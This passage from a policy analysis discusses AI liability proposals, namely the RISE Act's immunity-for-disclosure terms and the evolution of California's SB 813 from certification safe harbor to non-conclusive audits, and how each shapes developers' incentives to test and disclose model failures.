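Staufer and colleagues examined public information about 30 AI agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) and found no internal safety results for 25 of them. McCaslin and colleagues described similar gaps in reports on biological and chemical tests. When a developer publishes no results, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the test or withheld a bad result. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this uncertainty lets firms conceal bad results.

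Requiring developers to say which tests they ran, and which they didn't, would take little effort, reduce that confusion, and make skipping a test more embarrassing. Nobody seems to have measured whether SB 53 has led developers to test more or less, and a year of system cards written by the companies would be poor evidence either way.

### The RISE Act

Some legislators want to give AI developers legal protection in exchange for disclosure. On 12 June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act. It would make developers immune from civil liability for errors their AI products make while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using them for a client.

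To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card would cover training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations, and the specification would contain the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known failures. It would lose its immunity for reckless or wilful misconduct.

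If a doctor uses a model that overlooks a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor but not a developer that had met the conditions. The patient might recover no damages if the doctor had used the model with reasonable care. The bill would not have protected Larkfield from a lawsuit by the business whose network a hacker attacked, because a hacker is not a professional serving a client.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) argued that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. It denied that the bill gave AI blanket immunity. The best argument for the bill is that professionals can judge a tool only if they know its weaknesses, and immunity gives developers a reason to publish those weaknesses.

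Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that advised on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill but had three reservations, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). He worried that a company could accept liability and keep its documents secret, that the 30 days allowed for updates could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might black out too much. The bill limits redactions in the specification to trade secrets unrelated to safety and requires a written reason for each. It has no exception for security, so a developer might have to publish instructions that help an attacker.

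The update rule has a worse flaw, since it gives developers a reason to stop testing after release. A developer would have 30 days to revise its documents after it "discovers a new and material failure mode", and could lose its immunity if a late update caused harm. Each discovery would set a new deadline, which a company could avoid by no longer testing. A court might call deliberate ignorance reckless, but the bill would be safer if it required continued testing.

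The bill also requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. That would raise standards if the leading companies tested well, but it would not stop them all from cutting back on testing together. As of April 2026, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), listed no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

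### SB 813 before and after

California considered a much broader safe harbor in SB 813, then removed nearly all of it. The first version would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to most claims for injury or property damage. The table shows how the protection shrank.

| Version | Who assesses the AI | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
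|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private organisations that the attorney general designates | Certification defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Same | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but contrary evidence can overcome this |
| Signed September 2026 | Auditors, who can apply to a state agency for designation | An audit that follows a state-identified standard is relevant but does not decide the case |

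Supporters of the first version argued that technology changes too quickly for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster. The protection would give developers a reason to submit to those experts. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify good faith.

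The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) contains the most detailed criticism. The defence would have covered businesses that used a certified product as well as its developer. A company could have noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway and owed nothing to the family of a pedestrian one of them killed. The committee thought such companies would avoid investigating dangers so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. It also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

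Industry trade groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and TechNet preferred to build on established standards bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, objected to the immunity. They pointed out that a company can already argue in court that it met good industry standards, and that a judge or jury can reject the argument if the standards were poor.

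The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that developers had taken due care. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (California Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) describes that version, from May 2025. Under it, Larkfield's certificate would have helped only until the plaintiff produced good evidence of carelessness, perhaps the engineer's memo about identity checks. By January 2026 the bill had a new structure under a state commission, described in *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026). The final law dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency.

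Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which nobody is required to hire. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this.

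The final version of SB 813 avoids the dangers of immunity but gives developers little legal reason to volunteer for audits. Larkfield could show a favorable audit to the court, but a plaintiff could probably get an unfavorable one in discovery, since the bill creates no privilege for audits and does not bar their use at trial. A developer that expects good results will therefore be more willing to hire an auditor than one that is worried about the results. Customers, insurers or a later law could change that by requiring audits.

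Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Even so, a company that pays for an audit can choose a different firm next year. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by McNerney's office. An auditor that had to find that money elsewhere would be more independent, but it might run fewer tests.
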